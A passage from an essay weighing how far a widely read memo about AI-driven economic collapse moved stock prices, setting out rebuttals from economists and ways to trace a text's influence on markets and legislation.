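According to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*, CNBC reported that people on trading floors were citing the memo as a factor in that Monday's losses. But *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) explained the losses without mentioning the memo. It cited Trump's announcement on Saturday of 15 percent tariffs on imports, up from the 10 percent he had announced on Friday, and Anthropic's release of tools that threatened software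 companies.

The largest falls had different explanations.

| Company | Fall | Explanations offered |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | News that Claude can modernize programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | The memo, but also its stakes in software companies and trouble at another lender |
| American Express | 7.2% | The memo |
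| DoorDash | 6.6% | The memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Heavy snow |

About a quarter of the Dow's 822-point fall, the most widely quoted number, came from IBM, whose shares fell for a separate reason. The Dow weights companies by share price, so a one-dollar change in any member's price moves the index by about six points. IBM fell by $33.78, according to *Stock Market Update*, which accounts for about 200 points.

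The timing of Monday's fall is also some evidence against the memo as its cause. The memo had been online since Sunday, but the S&P 500 opened almost flat on Monday and briefly rose, as Sosnick (2026) noted that day in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. If investors had read the memo over the weekend and believed it, they should have sold at the opening. The memo could still have pushed prices down later in the morning as more people talked about it.

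Fear of AI had also driven stocks down without the memo. On 12 February the S&P 500 lost 1.6 percent as investors sold companies that AI might hurt, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026). That fall was larger than the one after the memo.

The best evidence that the memo moved share prices comes from the companies it named. If DoorDash's shares usually move twice as far as the market, a 1 percent fall in the S&P 500 would explain a 2 percent fall in DoorDash, leaving 4.6 percentage points that tariffs and COBOL can't easily explain. Other companies named in the memo, including American Express, Visa, Mastercard and Uber, also fell by much more than the market. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the memo didn't name, minute by minute. On the available evidence, the memo probably caused much of the fall in a few companies and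 a small, unknown part of the fall in the market as a whole.

Even a large effect wouldn't mean that investors believed the story. If the memo caused the entire 1 percent fall, and the market would be 38 percent lower in Citrini's future, investors needed to raise the probability of that future by only about 3 percentage points (1/38). Investors who hadn't changed their minds about AI could also have sold because they expected other people to read the memo and sell.

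### The rebuttals

Economists and investors criticized the memo within days. Lichtenberg describes a report by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier and daily use of AI at work was stable. He argued that new technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He also argued that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, demand would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

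The main objection concerned demand. When AI lets companies produce more at a lower cost, prices should fall, so consumers can buy more with the same income. Owners of AI companies will also spend, invest or pay in taxes at least some of their profits. The economist Tyler Cowen asked where the revenue from AI would come from if most people couldn't afford what it produced. Krugman thought a recession was possible only if the people and firms that AI harmed were deep in debt and therefore cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for that.

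Krugman, one of the memo's critics, accepted that AI might disrupt companies like DoorDash, which would be enough to make DoorDash's shares worth less. Other commentators pointed to the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Later that week, the payments company Block said it would cut 40 percent of its workforce, and its chief executive gave AI as a reason. Block's shares rose 25 percent. That fits the memo's account of why companies would replace workers, but it doesn't show whether consumers as a whole will stop spending.

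*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which appeared the following month, modeled a similar crisis. In its simulations, rapid adoption of AI could cause a serious shortage of demand, but government redistribution could fully offset it if it was quick and large enough. The paper also lists four developments that would be strong evidence against such a crisis if all occurred by 2028: wages in occupations exposed to AI keep up with the average, new kinds of jobs appear at least as fast as in earlier periods of automation, falling prices raise the typical household's real income, and lenders see no unusual rise in defaults in the sectors most exposed to AI. An official worried by Citrini's story could track these indicators instead of deciding now whether to believe it.

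### Looking for a text's fingerprints

Better data wouldn't fully settle what caused a market to move or a legislator to act. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examined two other AI shocks, the releases of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, but moved mainly four to seven days after the release of DeepSeek R1. Choosing which days to study therefore required judgement, and both periods contained substantial unrelated news. Legislation is harder to trace, because a bill may take months to write and its drafts usually stay private, while market prices are recorded every second.

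A bill's content can be better evidence than its date of whether a text influenced the people who wrote it, because the bill may contain an idea they were unlikely to have found elsewhere. Suppose a bill that Kokotajlo influenced has a 20 percent chance of limiting AI companies to spending 10 percent of their computing power on AI research, while any other AI safety bill has a 1 percent chance. Finding that limit in a bill would make the odds that he influenced it 20 times higher. A requirement for more transparency would hardly change the odds, because many other people have asked for it.
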